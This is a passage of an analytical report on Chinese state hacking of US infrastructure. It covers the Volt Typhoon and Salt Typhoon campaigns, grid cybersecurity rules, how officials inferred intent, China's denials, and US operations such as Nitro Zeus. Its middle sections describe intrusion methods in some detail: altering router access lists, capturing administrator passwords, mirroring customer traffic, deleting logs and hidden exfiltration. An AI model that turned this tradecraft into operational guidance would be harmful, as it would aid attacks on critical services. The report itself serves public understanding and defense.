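Littleton learned of the hackers from the FBI, which has not explained publicly how it knew. Sensors had been running on the OT network since August, but as far as public accounts show, they hadn't led anyone to the intruders before the FBI called. After the call, the sensors showed where the hackers were going and convinced Lawler that the problem was real. Littleton would have had much more trouble acting on the tip without them, and it might have kept overlooking the traffic if the FBI hadn't called.

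The FBI's warning nearly failed because it came from a stranger asking the utility to click a link, as a criminal might. Lawler now advises other managers to get to know their regional FBI office before they need it.

### What the mandatory standards cover

No federal rule required Littleton to have the sensors. The grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, apply to the bulk electric system, which is broadly the power plants and high-voltage lines that carry electricity between regions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. They mostly don't cover local distribution. Littleton's substation receives power at 115 kilovolts, above the usual 100-kilovolt threshold for the bulk system, but it serves local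 customers, and Lawler says the utility is not part of that system.

The standards classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much their failure could harm the wider grid. Even the low category generally includes only systems at fairly large facilities. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) cites as examples small substations above 100 kilovolts and power plants of at least 75 megavolt-amperes, roughly 75 megawatts.

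FERC has been extending the requirements:

- In June 2025 it approved a standard for monitoring traffic inside a network, which could expose an intruder who has already passed the firewall. As Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* explains, this covers all high-impact systems but only those medium-impact ones that people can reach from outside.
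- Since April 1, 2026, operators of low-impact systems have had to control their vendors' remote access, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*.
- FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved further rules for low-impact systems in March. Operators will have to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic entering or leaving.

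FERC justified the March order by arguing that a coordinated attack on many low-impact facilities could do far more harm than an attack on one. Haugh's scenario of simultaneous outages is based on much the same idea. But the order covers about 1,673 organizations, including only "certain distribution providers." The standards are meant to keep the wider grid stable, and losing Littleton's 40 megawatts would barely affect it. Excluding the others makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't account for the harm to a town that loses its own power, or the political effect of several towns losing theirs at once.

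In comments on the proposal, Tammer Haddad cited Volt Typhoon and argued that detecting intruders is not enough if nobody has to respond. FERC answered that operators are already required to have incident response plans. It also turned down Haddad's request for a federal task force on small-utility security, saying it was outside the scope of the rulemaking.

In *Grid cybersecurity*, Miller told Roberts that security is largely up to the states where federal rules don't apply. Massachusetts legislators have considered a bill that would require towns to report cyberattacks. Otherwise, small utilities depend mostly on voluntary help of the kind that brought the sensors to Littleton. By early 2025, the American Public Power Association's cybersecurity programs had awarded more than $14 million to 32 utilities.

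## Why US officials read Volt Typhoon as preparation for war

US officials inferred from Volt Typhoon's choice of victims and its behavior inside their networks that it was preparing for war. They have not reported that it stopped a pump or opened a breaker. The public evidence is much stronger for some parts of this inference than for others, and officials have stated the conclusion both cautiously and in alarming terms.

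### What the agencies concluded

The fullest public statement of this view is the February 2024 advisory. CISA and the other American agencies called the group's targets and behavior "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage or intelligence gathering operations." They assessed with high confidence that it was pre-positioning itself in office networks to reach and disrupt operational technology (OT). They based this on their own work at organizations the group had broken into.

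The agencies expressed high confidence about the purpose of the access, but wrote only that they were "concerned about the potential" for its use to cause disruption during a period of tension or a war. In American intelligence reports, a confidence level describes the quality of the information and reasoning behind a judgment. An agency can therefore be highly confident that a government wants an option and have no firm view on whether it will use it.

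The foreign agencies that joined the advisory made narrower statements about their own countries. The Canadian agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure. The Australian and New Zealand agencies said their countries' infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity.

A week earlier, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had tied the campaign to a possible war over Taiwan, the self-governing island China claims. In written testimony to a House committee, *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024), he said the intelligence agencies had assessed that China was trying to set up "back doors to cripple vital assets and systems" in case it invaded. The aim would be to limit American help to the island. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Wray told the committee the hackers were preparing to "wreak havoc" "if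 and when China decides the time has come to strike," which leaves the decision to attack in the future. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told the same hearing that China was preparing for opportunities to incite "societal panic and chaos," according to SecurityWeek.

The 2025 edition of the intelligence agencies' unclassified *Annual Threat Assessment* named Volt Typhoon and described it as a campaign to pre-position access for attacks during a crisis or conflict, MeriTalk reported. The 2026 edition said that China and Russia were continuing their pre-positioning efforts, and that China had shown it could compromise American infrastructure "for both espionage and strategic advantage in the event of a conflict" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

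The 2026 edition does not name Volt Typhoon, and BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticizes this omission as understating the threat. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, also complain that the edition hedges on specific operations under way. But the agencies still say that China is pre-positioning.

The 2026 assessment gives a more modest estimate of the damage than Wray or Easterly did. It says that the United States, if it intervened in a war over Taiwan, would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector" from Chinese cyberattacks. It also says that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, which, if correct, means China was preparing for a war without having decided to fight one.

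### From moderate to high confidence

Microsoft published the first public report on Volt Typhoon in May 2023. It had only moderate confidence that the hackers were working toward the ability to disrupt communications. It also said the group typically focused on espionage, and that its observed behavior suggested it intended "to perform espionage" and stay hidden for as long as possible.

Nine months later the American agencies ruled out traditional espionage with high confidence. They had better evidence than Microsoft, but they were also making a broader claim. Microsoft's judgment was about communications between the United States and Asia, and it relied on what the company could see through its own products. The agencies' judgment covered OT in several sectors, and they made it after working inside victims' networks and finding that the group had come close to industrial controls.

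The agencies also had secret intelligence. Wray testified that 97 percent of the FBI's raw technical reporting on malicious hackers in the second half of 2023 came from Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications through American companies without individual warrants. He said the law lets the FBI follow Chinese hackers across the internet and see whether they are only researching a victim or have already broken in. Such surveillance is good evidence of what hackers do. Their orders, or their discussions of what the access was for, would be better evidence of purpose, but the government has not published any.

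### The argument behind the judgment

The official case, together with the points its defenders usually add, has five premises:

- The victims had little that a spy would want.
- The intruders took little except passwords and documents about OT.
- They came back to renew their access but did not visibly use it.
- Some of the victims were in places that matter for moving American forces in the Pacific.
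- Chinese military writing values the disruption of an enemy's infrastructure.

US officials conclude that China wanted the access for disruption in a future conflict. Much of their argument is by elimination. If the intruders were not spying or after money, sabotage is the main purpose left. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that they were not spying, which varies from victim to victim.

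### What the victims had to offer a spy

Tim Haugh, the former NSA director, made this claim most strongly when he said the utilities had no economic or intelligence value to China. That seems nearly right for a small water or electricity company. Wray made the related point at the hearing that the hackers were "not focused just on political and military targets."

Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were the kinds of organizations that spies routinely target. Microsoft's list included government bodies, manufacturers, information technology companies and educational institutions. CISA listed communications first among the sectors where it had mainly seen intrusions, and telephone and internet companies are among the most useful targets for a spy. If the agencies had considered only the communications victims, they would have had much more trouble dismissing espionage as the motive.

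A spy might also target a company with few secrets of its own because of its customers, and some victims, perhaps including Littleton, may have been hacked only because their firewalls were unpatched. A victim's low intelligence value is evidence of planned sabotage only if the intruder chose that victim, or chose to stay after learning what it was.

### Thefts and return visits

CISA wrote that the group mainly collected information that would help it cause physical effects later. The main example is the theft of OT diagrams and manuals, which is probably the best single piece of public evidence for the official reading. A competitor of the equipment's manufacturer might want such documents, but it would have less reason to want a utility's passwords year after year.

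The agencies described this theft more cautiously than many summaries of the advisory do. They said the intruders "likely" got the files out of the network, and they reported this at one victim. Much of what the group collected concerned the network itself. At one organization, the hackers copied the record of successful logins, apparently to learn when and how employees signed in. At another, they kept a log of somebody's keystrokes and open windows. Both a spy and a saboteur would need this information to stay hidden.

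Investigators also cannot safely conclude that they found every theft, because the group deleted logs and some of its intrusions had lasted five years before anyone investigated. Black Lotus Labs has since described thefts of documents about military operations, which weakens the claim that the group took little, at least for its later victims.

The return visits are harder to explain as ordinary spying. Each visit risked discovery, and an intruder who takes that risk only to get fresh passwords presumably expects the access to be more useful later.

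CISA took the hackers' quiet behavior only as a sign that they wanted to keep their access. A spy might also want to keep a foothold at a port, to watch military cargo once a crisis began. To infer that the hackers were preparing for disruption, the agencies also needed the evidence that they had stolen operational technology (OT) documents and tried to reach control systems.

No single public case contains all of this evidence, though the water utility comes closest. The advisory describes different victims, reporting what happened "in one confirmed compromise" and then in another. CISA says the pattern was typical of the intrusions it identified, and it has seen many more than the public has.

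### Bases and Chinese military writing

Guam is the clearest reason to connect the campaign with a Pacific war. American aircraft and ships would depend on the island in a conflict over Taiwan, and both Microsoft and CISA found victims there. Wray also said China-backed hackers had entered the networks of a major American transportation hub. In that statement, he did not name the hub, say whether the military used it, or attribute the intrusion to Volt Typhoon.

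Military bases buy much of their power, water and telephone service from civilian companies, so an attacker could hinder a base without entering its own networks. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an essay from Air University, the US Air Force's professional school, reads Volt Typhoon as preparation for such an attack. Its title adapts a military term for the groundwork done before an operation. The essay also notes that no American organization keeps a combined record of which civilian systems serve which bases and where foreign hackers have been. Without one, it is hard to tell whether victims that matter to the military are more common than chance would produce. Black Lotus Labs found many of Volt Typhoon's victims in Hawaii, California and Texas, but California and Texas are also the two most populous states.

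CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* says that Chinese military hackers infiltrated American bases overseas in the Volt Typhoon campaign and showed that they could sabotage them. The 2024 advisory doesn't say this. It describes break-ins at infrastructure organizations, in Guam among other places, and doesn't say which branch of the Chinese state the group belongs to.

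That last point affects how much Chinese military writing can add, as does the scarcity of sources that Buchanan and Cunningham noted. A doctrine that favors attacks on infrastructure would make it more likely that China's armed forces were looking for this kind of access, but it would be weaker evidence about Volt Typhoon if the group worked for a civilian intelligence service. The doctrine makes the official reading more plausible, but Wray's written testimony cites no Chinese military texts, and the agencies based their advisory on investigations of the intrusions.

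The premises support the agencies' judgment better together than separately. Spying explains the breaches of communications companies and the theft of military documents well, but it doesn't explain well why the intruders would take relay manuals, try default passwords on control equipment and wait in a water company's network. The agencies' judgment about pre-positioning seems right for the victims where those things happened, but the public evidence leaves more doubt about the others.

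### Other readings

The main alternatives accept that China could use some of the access for disruption. They disagree about what it wanted the access for.

The intrusions may be a form of deterrence or coercive signaling, meant to show the United States that intervening in a war over Taiwan would bring trouble at home. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, interpreted later remarks by a Chinese official this way, telling The Wall Street Journal that China wants American officials to know it has the capability and is willing to use it. The American agencies accept part of this reading. According to MeriTalk, the 2025 threat assessment said Chinese strikes on infrastructure would aim to deter American military action, as well as to cause panic and hinder the deployment of forces.

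The hackers spent years deleting logs and imitating employees, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to deter, because a threat cannot deter someone who does not know about it. China might have planned to reveal the access in a crisis, although the victims would then have started looking for it. It seems more likely that China originally meant to keep the access secret and that any signal came after Microsoft and the American government had made the campaign public.

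On the contingency reading, China gathered access in case it needed it, without having decided to attack. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, described a similar motive in March 2026, when she said that foreign hackers, including China's, sought access to collect intelligence and to "create options for future disruption" (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*).

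Buchanan described attackers' need to gain and hold access before an attack. CFR's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* describes the same constraint on American operations against China. A foothold from 2019 could therefore result from a standing instruction to collect access, with no particular operation in mind.

This reading is close to the 2024 advisory, which used milder language than the hearings. On this reading, the access is weaker evidence that war is coming but almost as dangerous if war comes, since China could form a plan later.

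Volt Typhoon may have been spying on military logistics. Data from ports, airlines and communications companies could show China how American forces would move, which military planners would want to know even if they never intended to disrupt anything. Microsoft's 2023 report is consistent with this explanation, since Microsoft expected the group to conduct espionage and found victims in transport and shipping. Black Lotus Labs' later account of stolen documents on military operations fits it even better.

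Espionage on logistics explains the intrusions into water companies less well. A spy might learn something about a base from how much water or power it used, but would not need to know how the utility's switchgear operated. Such espionage probably explains some of the campaign, but not the intrusions that alarmed investigators most.

The hackers may have had different purposes at different victims, or more than one at the same victim. Lin (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, argues that Beijing has enough people to run separate campaigns for espionage, target selection, access and pre-positioning at the same time. Lin was describing Chinese hacking as a whole, but this may also apply to Volt Typhoon. If SYLVANITE hands footholds to VOLTZITE, as Dragos believes, the hackers who break in might not know what the next team will do with the access.

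A mixture of purposes fits the range of victims better than any single purpose. It is also hard to disprove, because almost any new finding could fit one purpose or another. The explanation is useful only if analysts specify which victims served which purpose.

The following evidence would help to separate the readings:

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for a planned attack | Tools tested against equipment at particular victims; a target list tied to a military operation | Orders to collect access generally, with no operation attached |
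| Deterrence or signaling | Chinese hints about the access before May 2023 | Orders to keep it secret even during a crisis |
| Contingency access | Standing instructions to enter any useful network and wait | A date or event on which the hackers were to act |
| Espionage on military logistics | Regular theft of cargo, fuel or troop movement records | Continued work on controls at sites with no military customers |
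| A mixture | Different teams, or consistently different thefts, in different sectors | The same behavior at nearly every victim |

Investigators could find tested tools or stolen cargo records in a victim's network, but most other evidence would have to come from inside the Chinese government. For now, the best explanation is probably contingency access for the infrastructure intrusions and espionage for many of the others. Contingency access fits the years of waiting, and it does not require China's leaders to have decided on a war. American agencies say those leaders have not scheduled one.

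### China's account

China rejects all of these readings because it denies that the group works for it. On April 15, 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company 360 Digital Security Group published a report on Volt Typhoon. The report's title called the affair a "Conspiratorial Swindling Campaign" by American intelligence agencies, directed at Congress and taxpayers, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* (2024). The report identified Volt Typhoon as a criminal ransomware group that calls itself Dark Power, according to HITB's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China*. Ransomware groups lock or steal victims' files and demand payment.

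A second report followed in July, with a national engineering laboratory for antivirus technology joining the contributors. It accused the United States of promoting the Volt Typhoon story since 2023 as part of a worldwide disinformation campaign, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop smearing China, contribute to cyberspace security* (2024). China's foreign ministry endorsed both reports and accused the United States of cyberattacks against China.

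Part of the Chinese account is that American agencies gain from the story, and this has some merit. When Wray testified about the back doors, he also defended Section 702 and supported a request for an additional $63 million for the FBI's cyber work. Wray told Congress that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of that staff worked only on China. Outsiders also cannot examine the secret intelligence behind the attribution. But an agency can benefit from a true warning as easily as from a false one, so its motive is only a reason to check its claims.

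Some of the officials' claims can be checked. Microsoft published its technical findings separately, and other companies have reported on the group since. Littleton's manager saw the logs of the intruders' activity, and the utility had to rebuild its network. Fabricating the intrusions would have required many companies and victims to cooperate, which is very unlikely. The evidence of who was responsible is weaker.

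The other part of the account, that the hackers were criminals, is possible in principle, but their behavior is strong evidence against the ransomware explanation. A ransomware group makes money by letting its victims know it is there. Volt Typhoon remained in some networks for years, and neither CISA's advisory nor the public accounts of Littleton mention a demand for payment. Some criminals do break into companies to sell the access, and criminals also use stolen passwords and unpatched firewalls, but they would have little use for diagrams of relays unless they had a buyer. The behavior is weaker evidence that the Chinese government directed the group. The public still depends largely on attribution by Western governments and companies for that conclusion.

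### The Geneva meeting

The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (April 2025) reported that Chinese officials had come close to contradicting their government's denials. They did so at a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Nate Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, led the US side. About a dozen representatives of the two countries attended, including officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

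According to the Journal's sources, the Americans said China did not seem to understand how dangerous pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was, or how far the United States would regard it as an act of war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither Wang nor the other Chinese officials said directly that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said most of the US delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

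Global Times reported that China's foreign ministry rejected the story the day after it appeared. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025) calls it "complete disinformation."

Some retellings lost the ambiguity. Paganini (2025) is headlined *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, but the article describes indirect remarks that the Americans interpreted as an admission. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, kept the qualification and added, "No surprise."

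The Journal did not publish Wang's exact words, only a summary from unnamed people on the US side, who already believed that China was responsible and were hearing a reply to their own accusation. Wang might have meant that China broke into the networks because of Taiwan. He might also have meant that disputes like this one would continue as long as the United States armed Taiwan, which would not be an admission. The statement that "most" of the delegation heard an admission suggests that some were less certain.

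Even so, if the Journal's sources described the exchange accurately, Wang's remark modestly strengthens the case that China was behind the campaign. If China had nothing to do with the hacking, Wang could easily have repeated its public claim that criminals were responsible, instead of departing from it. The link to Taiwan also fits preparation for a conflict better than general spying.

Wang's remarks are much weaker evidence of what China originally intended. He spoke nineteen months after Microsoft exposed the group and perhaps six years after its earliest known intrusions. By then the campaign was no longer secret, so China had little to lose by using it as a warning. Cary's interpretation of the meeting as signaling could therefore be correct even if the hackers first broke in for another reason.

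The American delegation also wanted to convey doubts that President Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. This may have been a courtesy that gave Beijing a way to stop without embarrassment. If the doubts were sincere, they complicate the idea that China's leaders directed a war plan, since a military or intelligence unit might have collected much of the access on its own initiative. Cary thought a Chinese official would have acknowledged the hacking only on instructions from the highest level of Xi's government. The delegation and Cary could both be right, because the leadership may have learned the details only after the United States published them.

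## Salt Typhoon: telecommunications access read as espionage

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for another Chinese state hacking group, which broke into American telephone and internet companies. US officials read Volt Typhoon's access as preparation for disruption, but from early on they described Salt Typhoon's as espionage. Both groups entered through unpatched network equipment, collected administrators' passwords and kept their access for years. Officials reached different conclusions mainly because of what Salt Typhoon took.

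### What the hackers took

American newspapers reported the first breaches in August and September 2024. On November 13, the FBI and CISA issued a joint statement describing a "broad and significant cyber espionage campaign" at multiple telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

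Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers sought call records for a large number of customers and obtained call audio and the text of messages from a much smaller group. Call records give the date, time and recipient of a call or text but not its content. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reported that the hackers targeted the conversations of people including Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president.

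The hackers got the surveillance information by breaking into several carriers' lawful intercept systems, which handle government requests to tap a line. The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires carriers to build their networks so that the government can tap a line when it has legal authority to do so. In *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, Lewis told a Senate subcommittee that such requests could show China which of its agents the United States had detected.

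Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said the hackers had used the call records and some law enforcement orders to map who was calling whom and whom the United States suspected of spying. His account appears in the Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*, a reprint of a Washington Post story.

### Inside the carriers' routers

In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, described the hackers' methods in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). They wrote that the activity "partially overlaps" with what companies call Salt Typhoon, so some of the details may concern other hackers.

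The intruders concentrated on routers, including the large ones that carry a provider's backbone traffic and the smaller ones that connect its customers. They used published flaws, one from 2018, and the agencies had seen no zero-days. The US government already knew about the carriers' weaknesses. According to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, a June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned that attackers anywhere could readily compromise American networks, and CISA withheld it from the public for four years.

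Once they controlled a router, the hackers added their own addresses to its list of permitted connections and opened extra ways to log in. They then recorded the traffic between the router and the server that checks administrators' passwords. Some of these passwords crossed the network unencrypted or weakly protected, so the recordings could give the hackers access to more routers.

The hackers copied traffic from particular customers' networks using router functions that engineers use for troubleshooting. These functions record the data passing through a router or send a copy of it elsewhere. The hackers sent stolen data out through hidden channels, sometimes over the direct links on which providers exchange traffic, where the high volume makes theft hard to notice. They also used private links between providers and customers to break into other networks.

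The agencies linked the operations to at least three Chinese companies that sell services to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and to units of the People's Liberation Army. American agencies have published less about who directs Volt Typhoon. The link to these companies somewhat supports the espionage reading, but their military customers mean the access could have other uses.

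### The number of victims

Fortune (2024) reported that Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, announced the ninth American telecommunications victim on December 27, 2024. In November 2026 Gallagher still counted at least nine victims and named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream. T-Mobile found the hackers early and largely escaped harm. After months of searching, its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data center in Bellevue, Washington.

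Counts that cover all kinds of organizations are larger and less exact. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had hit at least 200 American organizations and 80 countries. According to Defense One, the FBI had also notified at least 600 organizations that the hackers were interested in their systems, though the hackers didn't necessarily get into all of them.

In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber intelligence official, gave the most recent official figure, estimating that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries. He called the threat "still very, very much ongoing," according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). Officials also differ on when the campaign began. The allied agencies dated it to at least 2021, while Leatherman said 2019.

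### Why officials called it espionage

Telephone companies are obvious targets for spies, and Salt Typhoon took what a spy would want from one. Governments have long done this kind of spying. Lewis told the senators that all great powers spy on communications and that the United States was "no slouch." The allied agencies also read the group's break-ins at hotel and transport companies as espionage, writing that the stolen information, combined with telephone data, could help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

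The choice of industry alone could not show that Salt Typhoon was spying, because communications companies were also among Volt Typhoon's main victims. But the stolen records and recordings gave officials direct evidence of espionage. Their judgment about Salt Typhoon is therefore better supported than the one about Volt Typhoon, which they reached largely by elimination, reasoning that the intruders took too little to be ordinary spies.

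The evidence supports the claim that the hackers were spying, but it doesn't show that spying was their only purpose. Investigators who find stolen call records can be sure that the intruder was collecting intelligence, but nothing they find in a network could make them equally sure that the intruder had no plans to disrupt it.

Some of Salt Typhoon's thefts resemble Volt Typhoon's. Salt Typhoon spent much of 2024 in a state National Guard's network. The group had also taken configuration files belonging to government and critical infrastructure organizations, according to a declassified government memo. The stolen data included administrators' passwords and network diagrams, which could help the group break into more Guard units, according to ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’*. A spy and a saboteur would both want these files. The plans of relays and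 switchgear that Volt Typhoon took are stronger evidence of sabotage, because they concern physical equipment and would be little use for intercepting messages.

Leatherman said Salt Typhoon's campaign went beyond traditional spying because the Chinese companies could choose their own targets and had broken into too many organizations in many industries. He was not accusing the group of planning sabotage. If the companies could choose their own targets, investigators should be careful about inferring the Chinese government's intentions from any one victim.

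### Whether the same access could interrupt service

An intruder who can change a router's settings to copy traffic can probably also change them to stop it. The allied agencies reported that the hackers had altered routing tables, the lists a router uses to decide where to send data, so that traffic went to equipment they controlled. Someone with that access could instead discard the traffic or erase the router's configuration. The agencies described the changes as a way to collect data and keep access, and reported no outages. Hackers had already cut off service on a national scale in December 2023 by attacking a Ukrainian carrier.

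In mid-2025, amid some debate about whether Salt Typhoon deserved more attention than Volt Typhoon, Leatherman thought the two groups were less different than some people believed. He said in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* that hackers who got in to spy can "pivot" to using the same access for destruction. *Inside Salt Typhoon*, from DomainTools, which sells threat intelligence, likewise calls the group a "dual-use capability" that serves everyday spying and could support wartime disruption.

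Lewis went further and thought it likely that the campaign had elements beyond espionage. He said the hackers might have left malicious code in the carriers' networks for later use. He gave no evidence from the carriers and relied on a comparison with Volt Typhoon, which he said had planted such code in American infrastructure. The comparison is weak because CISA reported no code built to damage equipment at Volt Typhoon's victims. Leatherman's more limited claim, that the access could be used either way, is much easier to defend.

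Lonergan and Poznansky distinguish Salt Typhoon from Volt Typhoon and classify it as espionage. One reason to agree is that China would lose intelligence if it used this access destructively. A carrier that is out of service has no calls to record, and its engineers would search every router afterwards. In peacetime, a spy agency would have good reason not to disrupt such a valuable source. That reason would be weaker in a war, when stopping American communications for a few days might be worth more to China than listening to them.

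Salt Typhoon's later behavior makes it harder to distinguish from Volt Typhoon. Leatherman told CyberScoop that the hackers were "largely contained" and "dormant" in the carriers' networks and were no longer actively taking information. CISA had treated long quiet periods at Volt Typhoon's victims as a sign that the group wanted to preserve its access. Salt Typhoon may have gone quiet only because defenders had contained it, since Leatherman also described the hackers as "locked into the location they're in." But in August 2025 he warned that they had hidden ways to return. A carrier that kept few logs and discovered the hackers only after the thefts had stopped might see little difference between them and Volt Typhoon.

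### Digital Realty and Comcast

Nextgov/FCW's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (June 2025) cited two unnamed people as saying the NSA had determined that Salt Typhoon had probably affected Comcast, the cable and internet provider. A third said that CISA had listed Digital Realty, which runs more than 300 data centers in 25 countries, as potentially compromised. CISA's wording was weaker than the NSA's, so the case for a breach was less firm for Digital Realty than for Comcast.

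Comcast said it had worked with government agencies and had found "no evidence that Salt Typhoon has impacted our enterprise network." Companies often use "enterprise network" to mean their internal systems, which the allied agencies later distinguished from the networks that deliver service to customers. Read strictly, Comcast's denial covers only its internal systems, though the company may not have intended the distinction. Digital Realty did not answer Nextgov/FCW's requests for comment. CISA and the NSA declined to comment, and the FBI did not respond.

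No one appears to have publicly confirmed either compromise since. SC Media and Gallagher did not include Comcast or Digital Realty among the victims they named in 2026, but they were giving examples rather than complete lists.

There are reasons to doubt both the official lists and the companies' silence. One of Nextgov/FCW's sources said that several agencies kept lists of confirmed or possible victims and that it was unclear whether the lists agreed. CISA's and the FBI's lists named different organizations. Outside lawyers had also told security staff at two large telecommunications companies, which the source did not name, not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon, so a company that reports finding nothing may not have looked.

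Analysts assumed that if the hackers entered Digital Realty, they did so to spy. Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, said they were probably trying to expand what they could monitor inside data centers. This assumption seems reasonable given the group's record, but it depends on knowing which group was responsible. Nobody has published evidence of what the hackers did at Digital Realty, if they were there at all. If officials had suspected Volt Typhoon instead, they might well have interpreted the same foothold as preparation for an attack.

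### What access at a colocation provider could reveal

Much of Digital Realty's business is colocation, which means renting space, power, cooling and network connections to customers who install their own computers. Its website listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients. Nextgov/FCW did not report that the hackers had reached any client's systems, and no public account connects the suspected compromise to a breach at an AI developer.

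An intruder could learn different things depending on which of the provider's systems it reached. The office network would probably hold contracts, floor plans, maintenance requests and records of how much power each customer uses. A spy could use these to work out who keeps equipment in which building and roughly how much, but not what the computers are doing.

An intruder in the equipment that connects customers to each other and to cloud services could see more. Hanselman said such an intruder might be able to monitor traffic that does not normally cross the internet backbone, such as stored data moving from a customer's machines in the building to a cloud service. Customers may protect this traffic less carefully because it never travels over the open internet. If they encrypt it, the intruder would mostly see which systems were communicating, when, and how much data they exchanged.

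Hackers who broke into the provider would not automatically gain access to its customers' computers. Customers usually control their own passwords and encryption keys, so the hackers would have to break into those machines separately or steal a login that worked on them. An AI developer's models could therefore stay out of reach even if the hackers had thoroughly compromised the building's operator. The developer would be more exposed if it sent copies of a model unencrypted over a connection the hackers were monitoring.

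Chinese state companies can also have equipment in these buildings without hacking anyone. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom still had extensive operations in the United States, including equipment in data centers, after regulators denied or revoked their telecommunications licenses. The committee considered this a security risk but did not claim that the three companies had knowingly taken part in Salt Typhoon's intrusions. Chinese experts quoted in Chen's *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (2026) said the allegations had no factual basis. Such a tenant can see its own traffic and whatever other networks exchange with it, but renting space does not give it access to its neighbors' machines.

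## US access to other countries' infrastructure

American officials regard a Chinese foothold in a power or water company as preparation for war. Journalists and foreign governments have said the United States sought similar access in Iran, Russia and China. The evidence for these operations is mostly weaker than the evidence for Volt Typhoon, because it comes from leaks, unnamed officials and a rival government's accusation. However, people who worked on the Iran operation have explained its purpose, which no one involved in Volt Typhoon has done publicly.

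### Nitro Zeus

In *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, Mazzetti and Sanger (2016) reported in The New York Times that the United States had prepared a large cyberattack on Iran in case nuclear negotiations failed and war followed. The plan, code-named Nitro Zeus, was to disable Iran's air defenses, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid. The makers of the documentary *Zero Days* learned of it from current and former participants in the Iran program, and the newspaper confirmed the outlines in its own interviews. The White House, the Pentagon and the office of the director of national intelligence declined to comment.

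The plan began under the Bush administration and grew in 2009 and 2010, when American officials feared that Israel would bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the fighting. They wanted to give President Obama a response short of full-scale war if Iran struck the United States or its allies. At its height, the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars.

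It also involved placing electronic implants in Iranian networks to monitor Iran's activities and, if the president ordered it, attack its infrastructure. The NSA's hacking unit was responsible for gaining and keeping access to the networks, while US Cyber Command would have carried out any attack. Because the implants were meant for both spying and sabotage, an Iranian engineer who found one could not have worked out which of the two it was for.

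Obama never gave the order, and officials shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal took effect. If Iran had discovered the implants in 2013, it could have concluded correctly that the United States was preparing to attack its power grid, but not that the United States had decided to attack. The US government spent years and a great deal of money on access that it hoped not to use. This precedent makes the contingency reading of Volt Typhoon more plausible, although it cannot show what China intended.

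The extent of the American access is unclear. Mazzetti and Sanger wrote that the plan "would have required" a presence in a vast number of Iranian networks, but did not say that the NSA achieved it. A later account, quoted in Just Security's *U.S. Cyber Command, Russia and Critical Infrastructure*, is firmer, saying that the implants were in systems that would let the United States bring down power grids. Neither account says whether the Americans removed the implants after the deal.

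Mazzetti and Sanger reported no Iranian reaction. In 2020, Iran's armed forces took the general position that unlawful intrusion into another state's public or private computer systems may violate that state's sovereignty, even if it causes no damage.

### Code in Russia's power grid

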